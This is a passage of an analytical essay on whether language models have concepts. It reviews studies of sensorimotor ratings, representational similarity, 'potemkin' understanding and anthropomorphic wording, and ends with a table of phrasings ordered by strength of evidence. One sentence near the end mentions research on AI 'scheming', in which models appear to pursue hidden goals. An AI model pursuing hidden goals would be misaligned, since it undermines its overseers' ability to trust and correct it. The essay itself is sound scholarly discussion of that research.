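People also disagree with one another, so the researchers tested whether each model agreed with individual people less than those people agreed among themselves. On the seven general scales, the four models did not do detectably worse in 16 of 28 comparisons. The same was true of only 4 of 24 comparisons for the six senses and 2 of 20 for actions with five body parts, and all six of those results came from GPT-4. The title's claim that models do not recover sensorimotor features therefore fits the other three models much better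 than GPT-4.

This benchmark is also more lenient than it looks, because individual ratings are idiosyncratic. A system that always gave the average person's answer would agree with each individual more than most individuals agree with each other. GPT-4 agreed with people about vision slightly more than they agreed among themselves, but this doesn't show that it knows more about seeing than they do.

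The study's OpenAI ratings date from May and June 2023, so they are weak evidence about current models. As *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* points out, the words also appeared in isolation, which is a problem for a word like "bat", whose two meanings involve different physical senses and actions.

Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025), in *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, welcome the study as a way to distinguish what people learn through language from what they learn through the senses and the body. The results for actions show how hard this is. Xu, Peng and colleagues suggest that models may do badly on actions because people seldom describe them, or because knowledge of actions depends more on having a body. More detailed writing would help a text-only model only if the first explanation is right, and the ratings don't show which one is.

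### What training on images adds

GPT-3.5 and PaLM were trained only on text, while GPT-4 and Gemini were also trained on images. To see whether the images helped, Xu, Peng and colleagues measured how strongly each scale correlated with vision in the human ratings. The correlation was 0.69 for how easy something is to imagine and 0.01 for taste. GPT-4 improved most over GPT-3.5 on the scales most closely related to vision. The correlation with vision accounted for about 70% of the variation in improvement across the 18 scales, compared with 26% for Gemini's improvement over PaLM.

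Differences other than images could explain this result. GPT-4 was not simply GPT-3.5 with images added, and the companies disclosed little about how they trained either pair of models. GPT-4 also came close to human agreement on taste, where GPT-3.5 had fallen far short, and photographs of food can hardly explain that. DeepSeek-V3, a later model trained only on text, performed about as well as GPT-4. Images may well help, but a proper test would need two models that differ only in whether they were trained on images.

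Further training on ratings has a much clearer effect. In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o-mini on human ratings of 2,358 English words and tested it on other words. Before this training, its ratings for vision had a correlation of −0.08 with people's, even though it accepts images. Afterward, its correlations were above 0.8 on 7 of the 11 senses and body parts. Training on Dutch ratings also improved its English ratings, and training on the senses alone improved its ratings for actions.

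The model had not tasted or touched anything new, so its agreement with human ratings cannot directly measure sensorimotor grounding, though the paper describes the result as a move towards "more embodied, grounded patterns". A simpler explanation is that the model already had much of the relevant information and learned how people turn it into a rating. This would also explain why the training did not carry over between tasks. When Wu and colleagues trained the model on sensory judgments in a question-and-answer format, its ratings barely improved, and on five of the eleven scales they did not improve.

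### What comes to mind for an abstract word

A person may be able to rate how emotional a word is without thinking of emotions when they hear it. Chlapanis and colleagues tested 21 models for this, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, using abstract words such as "justice". They repeated two earlier experiments in which people had listed the properties, situations or associations that came to mind for each word. The first used 293 words and asked for four properties per word, and the second used 236 words and asked for five.

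In the first experiment, the researchers sorted the answers into four groups: the senses and action, emotions and internal states, social life, and verbal associations. Models gave more verbal associations than people and fewer answers about emotions and internal states. The researchers then calculated the share of answers in each group for each word and measured how closely the models' shares correlated with people's across words, since a model could mention feelings as often as people do overall but for the wrong words. The best average correlation was about 0.37, compared with about 0.97 between two halves of the human participants. In the second experiment, which used different groups, the figures were 0.33 and 0.91. Larger models did no better than smaller ones.

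The human figures are a very high standard because each half of the group averages over many people. A single person who listed four properties per word would also match the group's average much less closely. Another problem is that the first experiment gave the models English translations of the original German words. But neither problem explains why the models resembled each other much more than they resembled people. If the low correlations came mainly from noise, the models should have differed from each other as much as they differed from people.

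The gap was far smaller when Chlapanis and colleagues asked the models to rate 751 nouns on 14 scales, such as how closely a word relates to emotion, taste or morality. The best model reached an average correlation of 0.76, against a human ceiling of about 0.89, and larger models did better. The researchers also found individual features in two of Google's small Gemma models that correlated with human ratings at between 0.6 and 0.8 on most scales. So the models have much of the information about how abstract words relate to emotion and the senses, but they use it less than people do unless prompted. Under a definition of concepts that emphasises use, this difference matters more than a low score on the rating task would.

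### How to compare two sets of representations

Researchers usually compare people and models by the distances between items, a method called representational similarity analysis. They can't match people's ratings to a model's activations entry by entry, because no single entry in an activation vector has to correspond to a labeled rating such as "taste". If people treat lemons and limes as similar and hammers as very different from both, researchers check whether the model's vectors for lemons and limes are close together and far from its vector for hammers.

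Here is a small example with ratings from 0 to 5, where the first number is for taste and the second for actions with the hand:

Person: lemon (5, 1), lime (4, 1), hammer (0, 4)

Model: lemon (1, 5), lime (1, 4), hammer (4, 0)

For the person, the distance between lemon and hammer is

√((5 − 0)² + (1 − 4)²) = √34 ≈ 5.8.

The distance between lime and hammer is 5, and the distance between lemon and lime is 1. The model's three distances are the same, so the two sets of distances correlate perfectly, even though the model has swapped the scales. It rates a lemon as something people handle but hardly taste, and a hammer as something they taste but never hold.

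This example, like the circle of colours, shows that matching distances do not establish what the representations are about, although a real model is unlikely to make this particular mistake across thousands of words.

The score also depends on which words are tested. If half name animals and half name tools, any system that separates animals from tools will get a fairly high score, even if its distances among the animals are random. A fair test therefore needs comparisons within categories, such as lemons with limes. It also needs a noise ceiling, an estimate of the highest score possible given how much people disagree.

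### Evidence that text is enough for human-like structure

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, report a much closer match. They mainly studied Meta's Llama 3 70B before any post-training, when it had learned only to predict text. They gave it a few descriptions, each followed by the right word, and then a new description to complete. For example, "Earth's natural satellite" should lead to "moon". They then analysed the model's activation just before it produced the word. This avoids the problem with "bat", because a description of a flying mammal fits only one of the word's two meanings.

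Given a description of an object, the model named the object correctly 79.5% of the time with one example in the prompt and 89.5% of the time with 24. To test whether it was just copying, the researchers gave it a description with a false label, such as a random string, and then asked about the same description. The model repeated the false label when that was the only example, but it gave the right word more often as they added correct examples of other objects.

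The distances among the representations were also stable. The pattern of distances with 120 examples in the prompt correlated at 0.80 with the pattern for one example and at 0.97 with the pattern for 24. This partly answers Shani's complaint that features recovered from models are unstable, at least when researchers study the whole pattern instead of single features. Across dozens of other models, those with patterns more like Llama's also tended to do better on tests of language and reasoning.

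The researchers compared this structure with several kinds of human judgment. It put objects into the same categories as people, such as food or animals, 90.6% of the time. For pairs of words, its similarity scores correlated with people's at 0.78, compared with 0.46 for an older method that gives each word a fixed vector. It also ordered things along scales, such as animals by speed. The correlation with human ratings was above 0.5 on 48 of the 52 scales, with a median of 0.82.

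The model did less well at predicting which of three pictured objects people would choose as the odd one out. Its representations predicted the choice 52.4% of the time, a little over halfway between guessing (33.3%) and the best possible score, which disagreement among people limits to about 67.7%. It did worst when people chose by colour or texture, and Xu, Zhang and colleagues compare this with what people born blind know about colour.

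The researchers also used the model's representations to predict brain activity in three people who were looking at pictures. The predictions worked in many parts of the visual system, especially those that respond to categories such as faces and places. This shows that text and pictures carry some of the same information, but not that the brain and the model represent it in the same way, because the researchers fitted a separate formula for each small region of the brain, and each formula could use whichever parts of the model's vectors helped with the prediction.

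The paper treats these results as support for conceptual role semantics, and they make it more plausible that a model can learn the relations among concepts from text. But the paper acknowledges that a model may not use these representations when it generates text in the usual way. It compares the representations with human judgments but does not test what changes when the representations are altered, so its evidence is stronger on how they are structured than on whether the model uses them.

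Du, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, relied entirely on odd-one-out choices. They collected 4.7 million choices about 1,854 objects from language models and from multimodal models, which also process images. They then used the choices to score each object on 66 dimensions, so that objects the models tended to keep together had similar scores. The resulting groups of objects resembled those found in people. According to Xinhua (2025), the dimensions also correlated strongly with activity in brain areas that respond to particular categories, and the multimodal models' choices were closer to people's than the language models' were.

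There are about a billion ways to choose three objects out of 1,854, so 4.7 million choices cover less than 1% of them. The 66 numbers summarise a pattern that extends to the rest, which is good evidence that the choices are systematic. But the numbers come from the models' outputs rather than their activations, so we cannot conclude from them that a model uses 66 dimensions of this kind internally. The multimodal models' advantage has the same possible explanations as GPT-4's advantage over GPT-3.5.

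The evidence for similarity and for difference conflicts less than the papers' titles suggest. Models sort everyday objects much as people do, and they differ most from people on colour, texture, bodily action and the feelings that people associate with abstract words.

### Typical members and efficient categories

People consider some members of a category more typical than others. They think a robin is a more typical bird than a penguin, for example, and they usually recognise typical members faster. In *From Tokens to Thoughts* (2025), Chen Shani, Dan Jurafsky, Yann LeCun and Ravid Shwartz-Ziv tested whether models' vectors reflect this, using psychological data from the 1970s on about a thousand items in 34 categories. When they grouped the items by their vectors, the groups matched human categories well above chance. But the distance between an item's vector and its category's vector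 was only weakly related to how typical people thought the item was.

They explain the difference as a trade-off between compression and detail. Their measure adds two costs:

cost = complexity + β · distortion

Complexity is the amount of information needed to say which group an item belongs to. For 16 items, this is 1 bit if they form two equal groups and 2 bits if they form four. Distortion is how much the items within a group differ from each other, and β sets how much weight distortion gets. Large groups are simple but lump unlike things together. By this measure, the groups built from the models' vectors were more efficient than human categories. Shani and colleagues conclude that models favour compression, while people keep details that may be useful in other situations.

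The weak results for typicality may be partly due to the choice of vectors. The original analysis used the vectors that words have before a model's first layer, which contain little information from context. Xu, Zhang and colleagues used vectors from a model that had processed a full description, and these captured gradual differences, such as how fast an animal is, quite well. The efficiency comparison also favours the models, because the grouping method selects groups with little internal variation, which the distortion term rewards. People's categories have to serve other purposes, such as deciding what to eat. Still, the finding shows that a model can put the same things in a category as people do without having the same structure within that category.

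### Correct definitions with wrong applications

People who can define a concept well can usually use it. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) argues that this does not hold for models. In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, failed to complete a poem in that scheme, and then acknowledged that its words did not rhyme. The paper calls such failures potemkins, after the fake villages supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great.

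Their argument starts from how exams work. Let f* be the correct way of sorting examples of a concept, and let Fₕ be all the ways in which people might sort them, including the mistaken ones. A keystone is a small set of questions S such that, for any f in Fₕ,

if f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*.

Anyone who answers the keystone questions correctly has understood the concept. This inference is valid only because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables, for example, will define it incorrectly and make the same mistake when writing one. The questions were designed for people, so if models can go wrong in ways that people do not, a model could answer them all correctly and still misunderstand the concept.

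The researchers tested seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. After a correct definition, they failed 40% of the time when asked to produce an example and 40% of the time when asked to edit one. When asked to classify examples, they were right about 72% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The paper reports this result as an error rate of 0.55 because it doubles the proportion of errors so that guessing would score 1.

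Whether these failures are inhuman depends on how people would do on the same test. Mancoridis and colleagues give examples of mistakes that they think a person who understood the concept would not make, but testing people would have been more convincing. Students often recite a definition and then misapply it, and some of the tasks were hard, such as identifying psychological biases in posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting. The rhyming tasks are also a problem because a model processes tokens and has no direct access to how words sound. It might understand what a rhyme is and still be bad at finding one, just as a person can know what a melody is but be unable to sing in tune.

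To find out whether the models had a consistent but mistaken idea of each concept, the researchers asked them to judge their own examples in a separate conversation. They scaled the results so that 0 meant perfect consistency and 1 meant guessing. The average was 0.22, but GPT-4o scored 0.64 and o3-mini, which OpenAI trained to reason before answering, scored 0.03. The models were therefore inconsistent in at least some of their failures.

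*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) tested self-consistency in ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Using 491 concepts from existing tests, it had each model produce something, such as a list of examples of a concept, and then judge it. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the models averaged 0.89 when judging a single valid example and 0.60 for lists of examples. GPT-5.2 scored lower than the older GPT-5 on both. The study did not repeat the earlier benchmark, so its results can't show whether newer models have fewer potemkins.

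GPT-4o, the least consistent model in the earlier study, was almost perfectly consistent on several of the new tests. Its score evidently depends heavily on the questions, so neither result is a good measure of how coherent its concepts are in general. Some of the measured consistency may also come from a tendency to say yes, and the researchers admit they have not fully separated the two.

Even a truly consistent model may not match human concepts, because it can apply the wrong rule every time. Mancoridis and Hitzig found that more self-consistent models were also more likely to repeat medical mistakes that doctors had identified. However, they compared only ten models, and a model's consistency on a particular concept did not predict its mistakes on that concept.

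### No concept, a different concept or a partial one

The talk *How would we know if a machine "has concepts"?* (2026), whose abstract has not been peer-reviewed, suggests studying models with methods developed for animals, infants and people with brain damage. It argues that current models succeed and fail in patterns unlike those of any natural intelligence, and that these patterns may reveal an essential part of what we mean by "concept" that earlier research mostly overlooked. For instance, someone with semantic dementia who calls a zebra a horse is losing the knowledge of what zebras are. A model that could explain the difference between the two animals but failed to tell them apart would have a different kind of problem.

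A mismatch with people does not by itself show that a model lacks a concept, because the working definition does not require a thinker's concepts to match ours. A dog, for example, presumably relies on smell much more than a person does to recognise other dogs. Low similarity is evidence that a model does not have the same concept as people, and it makes the model a poor guide to how people think. Showing that a model lacks a concept altogether would require failures with no stable pattern, such as answers that change with the wording or examples sorted no better than by guessing. The models in the potemkin study averaged 72%, which is better than guessing, but that average could include some concepts on which they were guessing.

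Stable errors are better evidence that a model has a different concept. If a model always counted limericks as haikus, both when writing poems and when judging them, we could reasonably say it used "haiku" for a broader category. But the model might instead have the ordinary concept and a false belief about haikus, like Burge's patient with arthritis. One test is to point out the error. If the model drops it and then sorts new poems correctly, that suggests a false belief.

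The sensory gaps fit the idea of a partial concept best. A model that groups lemons with other fruit and describes them as sour, but gets their texture wrong, can do much of what people do with the concept of a lemon. A blind person's concept of red is partial in the same way. Abstract words are a less clear case, because the models could rate how emotional a word was but mentioned emotions less often than people did. That may be a gap in the concept, or only a difference in what the models mention first. Researchers could test this by checking whether the models also leave out emotions when a problem depends on them, such as predicting how someone will react to an injustice.

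## Whether the word misleads, and what could replace it

If a model groups lemons with other fruit but gets their texture wrong, a researcher could report that it "has a concept of lemons." That wording is short and clear, but critics expect readers to read more into it than the experiments support. Defenders of the word "concept" answer that sciences often give ordinary words new meanings.

### Wishful names

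In the 1970s, AI researchers often gave parts of their programs names such as "UNDERSTAND" or "GOAL". McDermott (1976), in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, called these names wishful mnemonics, because they described what the programmer hoped the code would do. He warned that such a programmer "may mislead a lot of people, most prominently himself". He suggested calling the program's main loop "G0034" instead and seeing whether anyone still believed it carried out some part of understanding. The phrase was still in use in 2023, when the blog post *wishful mnemonics* described how the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell had listed the temptation to use such names among the fallacies in people's thinking about AI.

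Nobody writes the parts of a language model by hand, so researchers have nothing to name until after training. A sparse autoencoder's features start as numbered entries in a list, much like G0034, and get names only after someone has read the texts that activate them. McDermott's warning applies more to methods that start with the name. The emotion vectors in Claude began as a list of 171 words, so each vector had a name before anyone knew whether the name fitted. Suppose we renamed the "afraid" vector G0034 and told someone that it became more active as a user's dose of Tylenol rose. They would probably agree that it had something to do with danger, but they might not think of fear.

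Murray Shanahan applied a similar warning to language models in *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022). If someone types "The first person to walk on the Moon was" and the model produces "Neil Armstrong", Shanahan thinks the person has really asked which words are likely to come next, given the statistics of public text. He recommends that people who use words such as "knows" and "believes" keep reminding themselves how the models work. The advice is sensible, but his account of the question relies heavily on the training objective, and we cannot infer everything a model learned to do from that objective. His advice also concerns words that describe a whole system, while "concept" can name something inside it.

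How much the word "concept" implies depends on the sentence around it. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* that the verb in "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France" presents ChatGPT as a speaker. Similarly, "Claude has a concept of Mars" presents Claude as a thinker with a concept, while "researchers found a concept vector for Mars" does not. Freire and colleagues warn that even experts use language that assumes the understanding or agency in dispute.

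### Vocabulary that AI and brain science share

Floridi and Nobre (2024), in *Anthropomorphising Machines and Computerising Minds*, explain how AI came to have so many psychological words. Researchers in a new science need terms faster than they can invent them, so they borrow from neighbouring fields, and the borrowed words keep some of their old associations. "Attention" is one of their examples. In a language model, attention calculates how much weight to give each word in the context, whereas in psychology it means giving priority to the signals that matter for what a person or animal is doing. Floridi and Nobre consider the similarity superficial.

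Brain scientists, in turn, have borrowed terms from computing, and now describe neurons as encoding, decoding and transmitting information. Floridi and Nobre argue that this exchange makes computers and minds sound like each other. They don't discuss "concept", but the same problem could arise with that word. If psychologists describe a person's concept as encoded information, and AI researchers describe encoded information in a model as a concept, people and models will sound alike before anyone has compared them. Experiments that compare similarity judgments or test predictions about new behaviour reduce this risk, because their results don't depend on what researchers call the representations.

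Borrowed words also lead readers to conclude things researchers did not intend. *NLP Meets the World* (2025), a paper on how language-technology researchers talk to journalists, uses "hallucinate" as an example. A person who is hallucinating is presumably thinking, but researchers do not agree that a "hallucinating" model is thinking. "Concept" could mislead similarly. A person with the concept of a lemon can usually find one in a greengrocer's, so readers might expect a model with the concept to be able to do the same.

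Researchers can defend the word "concept" by saying they have defined it for their own purposes, but LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026) argue in *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* that this kind of defence can be part of the problem. They coin "glosslighting" for using a technically redefined word in a way that evokes its familiar meaning, while keeping the option of falling back on the technical one. This need not be deliberate, because funding and publicity reward exciting words whatever the writer intended. One of their examples is a well-known paper on "chain-of-thought" prompting, in which a model produces intermediate steps before its answer. The paper's title says that the technique "elicits reasoning", although the text leaves open whether the model is actually reasoning.

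Anthropic's announcement about Claude's unspoken words describes each internal pattern as "linked to a particular word", in a passage quoted by the journalist Mathew Ingram. That is a very modest claim, but the announcement also describes Claude as reasoning in its head. Anthropic's disclaimer was only about experience, so readers had to work out for themselves what "reasoning" and "concept" meant.

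Removing psychological words from a description does not automatically make it more accurate. The Free Press thought the announcement made Claude sound alive, and offered a plainer description, in which Claude has "code it can target and deploy" to answer prompts. But no programmer wrote the patterns as code, and "target and deploy" still makes Claude sound like an agent choosing among its tools.

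### How readers take such wording

Critics usually assume that human-like descriptions of AI change what people believe about it. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested this with 815 people in the United States. Most of them read seven or eight pages about either language models or recommendation systems, such as the software that suggests films on Netflix. Half of these readers got a version with human-like wording, and half got one without it. For example, the human-like version said that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other referred to "the mechanisms behind them". Participants answered questions about AI before and after reading.

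The wording made little difference to the 13 outcomes Hou and colleagues measured, which included who is responsible when AI causes harm, whether people might lose control of it, and whether it will replace doctors and teachers. They used Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit the hypotheses of an effect and of no effect. When they combined the two technologies, the data favoured no effect for 12 outcomes and were inconclusive for the other. For language models alone, the data favoured no effect for seven outcomes, were inconclusive for five, and weakly favoured an effect for one, which was whether AI will match human teachers.

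Another group of participants read articles about catastrophic risks from AI, and afterwards had a lower opinion of AI's effect on society and less confidence in safety testing. The Bayes factors in favour of these changes were about 147,000 and 37. A single reading session could therefore change people's views, but what the articles claimed mattered more than whether they used human-like language.

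An earlier experiment had a similar result. Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024), in *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, gave 954 people descriptions of fictitious AI products, with or without human-like language, and found no overall difference in how likely people were to trust the products. The type of product seemed to matter more. The result counts against *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'* (2026), in which Bender and Inie, who had both worked on the experiment, wrote that human-like language promotes misplaced trust. Their claim could still be true of people who use chatbots every day, since neither experiment tested exposure over months or years.

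These studies leave the main worry about "concept" largely untested. One of Hou and colleagues' questions was who is to blame when a restaurant's chatbot gives the wrong opening hours. Someone could start to believe that Claude understands what Mars is without changing their answer to that question. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) provides the closest evidence. People without specialist knowledge watched short videos about language models and then rated the models' mental capacities, and presenting the models as companions affected the ratings. But a video about companionship is a much stronger influence than the word "concept" in a report about vectors.

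None of these experiments tested the word "concept" itself, so the claim that it misleads readers is still untested. Researchers could easily test it by describing the same result to one group as "a feature for Mars" and to another as "Claude's concept of Mars", then asking both whether Claude could recognise Mars in a photograph, explain why it is red, or know what it is like to see it. If the second group expected more of Claude than the experiments had shown, that would support the claim.

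### Reasons to keep the word

Floridi and Nobre give good examples of words that changed their meaning without lasting harm. "Alcohol" comes from an Arabic word for a fine metallic powder used as eyeliner. People still talk about sunrise although almost nobody thinks the sun goes round the earth. James Watt measured the work of horses in coal mines to show customers what his steam engines could do, and defined one horsepower as 550 foot-pounds per second. Nobody now takes the term to mean that an engine contains horses. Floridi and Nobre hope that people will one day treat the vocabulary of AI the same way, and they doubt that anyone could reform it by decree.

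"Concept" is more likely to mislead than "horsepower", though. Watt's unit measures something that horses and engines both have, and he gave it a numerical value that anyone could check. Interpretability researchers have several incompatible definitions of "concept" and no unit. Readers also weren't tempted to believe that a steam engine was partly a horse, whereas many people wonder whether Claude has a mind. "Concept" could still become as harmless as "horsepower", but probably only if researchers agreed on a definition and readers learned it.

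A better reason to keep the word is that calling a vector a concept has testable implications. If a vector is only associated with the word "France", adding it should make the model more likely to output "France". If it works as a concept of France, swapping it for the China vector should also change the answers to several questions about the country. In Gurnee and colleagues' experiments, such swaps often worked for countries and often failed for number words. A label such as G0034 would not have implied such a test, and the word "concept" fitted some vectors better than others.

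This is a good argument for having a word for representations that a model uses across many tasks. It does not show that the word has to be "concept", since "reusable representation" would lead to the same predictions. The main advantage of "concept" is that people already know roughly what a concept is for, so they can think of further tests without a technical definition, though critics distrust the word because of that familiarity.

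### What neuroscientists mean by concept cells

Neuroscientists have used the word "concept" for parts of the brain without much controversy. In 2005, Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and colleagues reported recordings from single brain cells in people with epilepsy, whose doctors had implanted electrodes to find the source of their seizures. One cell responded to different photographs of the actress Jennifer Aniston but not to photographs of dozens of other people and things. Another responded to photographs of Halle Berry, a drawing of her and her written name. Quiroga later called such cells "concept cells", and few people take the name to mean that a cell understands who Halle Berry is.

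The Golden Gate Bridge feature closely resembles the Aniston cell, since it also responds to a name, a description and a picture. The evidence from models is better in one respect, because researchers can change a vector and observe the effect on the output, but can rarely do the equivalent with a single cell in a person's brain. In both fields, researchers also have trouble showing that a cell or feature responds to only one thing. The Aniston cell was later found to respond to Lisa Kudrow, Aniston's co-star in *Friends*, so it may have had as much to do with the programme as with the actress.

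A cell that responds to Halle Berry belongs to a patient who already has a concept of her. The patient can recognise her, name her films and tell her from other actresses, and doctors know this without looking at any cells. "Concept cell" is therefore a reasonable name. With a language model, it is disputed whether the model has a corresponding concept at all, and a vector's resemblance to a concept cell cannot settle that.

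Even in people, a concept cell is probably not the concept itself. Quiroga and colleagues found these cells in the hippocampus and nearby regions, but Vargha-Khadem studied young people who had acquired a great many concepts despite early damage to the hippocampus. Quiroga thinks the cells help people form memories involving the people and things they know. So the precedent supports using "concept vector" for a vector that responds to Mars in many forms, but it doesn't support calling that vector the model's concept of Mars.

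### Feature, representation or proxy

"Feature" is the alternative researchers use most often, and it doesn't imply a thinker. But in older machine learning, a feature is a property of the input, such as a patient's age, and in everyday English it is often something a product can do. A reader told that Claude has a Golden Gate Bridge feature might think it is a product function. The word also doesn't distinguish a vector that affects one kind of output from one the model uses for many tasks, which is the difference "concept" was supposed to capture.

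The phrase "a representation of the concept of Mars" distinguishes the vector from the concept, but it is ambiguous. It could mean that the vector represents Mars the way a person's concept does, or that the vector represents the human concept itself, as a psychologist's notes might. These are different things, since a thermostat represents the temperature without representing anybody's concept of temperature. "A representation of Mars" avoids the ambiguity, but it commits the writer to the view that the vector refers to the planet, which philosophers still dispute.

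The longer phrase also assumes that the vector matches a human concept. In *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!*, Freiesleben and König (2023) list the belief that neural networks accidentally learn human concepts among the misconceptions of their field. They point out that altering single units has small effects, and that people share concepts because they need to communicate and to handle many different tasks, while networks face neither demand. The second argument is good for networks that only classify images, but much weaker for language models, which learn from text people wrote to each other and have to answer questions on almost any subject.

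Boge (2024), in *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, proposes a new term for cases where a network does some of what a concept does. Boge takes a concept to be a fairly stable representation that a thinker can revise, combine with others and use when the thing itself is absent. Let T be a set of tasks. A structure x in a network is a functional concept proxy relative to T if

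x plays the same causal roles as a concept in every task t in T, but not in some task t′ outside T.

For example, a network might have a structure that does everything the concept of a dog would do in sorting photographs. If the network fails at a slightly different task because the structure has no link to legs or fur, the structure was only a proxy. Adversarial examples are inputs altered slightly, often in ways a person would not notice, so that a network gets them wrong. Boge expects these to expose proxies too.

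Boge has two reasons for not applying the word "concept" to neural networks. First, some philosophers think mental representation depends on consciousness, and there is little evidence that networks are conscious. Second, people can keep enriching a concept by connecting it with new ones, as biology students do when they start with a vague idea of epigenetics. Boge doubts that a network can do this if its training only minimises one fixed measure of error. The second reason now looks weaker, since training on one measure can involve a huge range of tasks, and a language model can use a new definition that appears in its context. Boge allowed that attributing concepts to networks might become "a lot more defensible" once they processed several kinds of input, as many now do.

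The definition is useful because it requires writers to name the tasks. "A proxy for the concept of a lemon in recipes" is more informative than "a concept of a lemon", and it helps other researchers see where to look for failures. But a writer who calls something a proxy is claiming that it fails somewhere, and that claim needs evidence too. The term may also cover too much. Boge thinks an automatic door with an electric eye presumably has a proxy for the concept of a person, although one that its designers put there. Taken literally, the definition might even make a blind person's concept of red a proxy for a sighted person's. Few people outside philosophy would know what "functional concept proxy" means.

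Bender and Inie recommend describing AI systems by what people use them for. They would replace the claim that a model is "good at" summarising with a statement of what it is "good for". This works well for products but helps little in describing a vector, because interpretability research is about how the system produces its output, not what people use it for.

### Five phrasings in order of strength

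No single replacement would suit every finding, because the experiments support claims of different strengths. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) makes a similar point about research on AI "scheming", in which models appear to pursue hidden goals. It accepts that researchers may have reason to infer something like beliefs or goals from a model's behaviour, but argues that the findings of many studies do not justify their wording. Writers can apply the same standard to "concept" by choosing the strongest phrase their evidence supports.

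| Phrasing | What it claims | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| A vector associated with X | Activations for texts about X tend to differ from others in this direction. | The vector scores higher on new texts about X than on comparable texts about other things. |
| A feature for X | The vector also influences output related to X. | It picks out X in different wordings and rarely responds to anything else. Adding or removing it changes output about X and leaves most other output alone. |
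| A representation of the concept of X | The model uses the state as information about X, and the state can be wrong about X. | The state affects several kinds of task. Tests separate X from things that usually accompany it, and there is a reason to count some responses as errors. |
| The model's concept of X | The model has a lasting resource for sorting, recognising and reasoning about X. | The same state combines with many others in unfamiliar tasks, and replacing it changes all the answers that depend on X. |
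| The model understands X | The model can also explain X and apply the explanation. | Its explanations hold up on new problems and agree with how it classifies and produces examples. If "understands" means knowing what X is like, none of these tests is enough. |

In Yascha Mounk's interview *David Bau on How—and Whether—Artificial Intelligence Thinks*, Bau, who helped develop network dissection, asks what information a network's representations contain and what the network uses that information for. These questions roughly match the first two rows. Just after drawing this distinction carefully, he shortens the first question to "what does it know", which goes well beyond the first row. That slip is easy to make in conversation.

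The Free Press's sentence about Mars falls between two rows. It reads: "Claude has a chunk of numbers that corresponds to the concept we call 'Mars'." A version in the style of the first row would be:

*When Claude processes a question about the fourth planet from the sun, its activations contain a pattern that researchers have matched to the word "Mars".*

In the style of the fourth row, it would be:

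*Claude has a concept of Mars, which it uses to answer questions about the planet even when nobody has mentioned it by name.*

The first version could be true even if the pattern had no effect on the answer "red". Researchers would have evidence against the second if they replaced the pattern with one for Venus and Claude's answer about the planet's colour changed but its answer about the number of moons did not. Readers cannot tell from the original sentence which version is meant. "Has" also suggests that the numbers are always there, although a model computes its activations afresh for each text. Because Mars was the journalist's own illustration, researchers would have to run the tests on Mars before anyone could assert either version.
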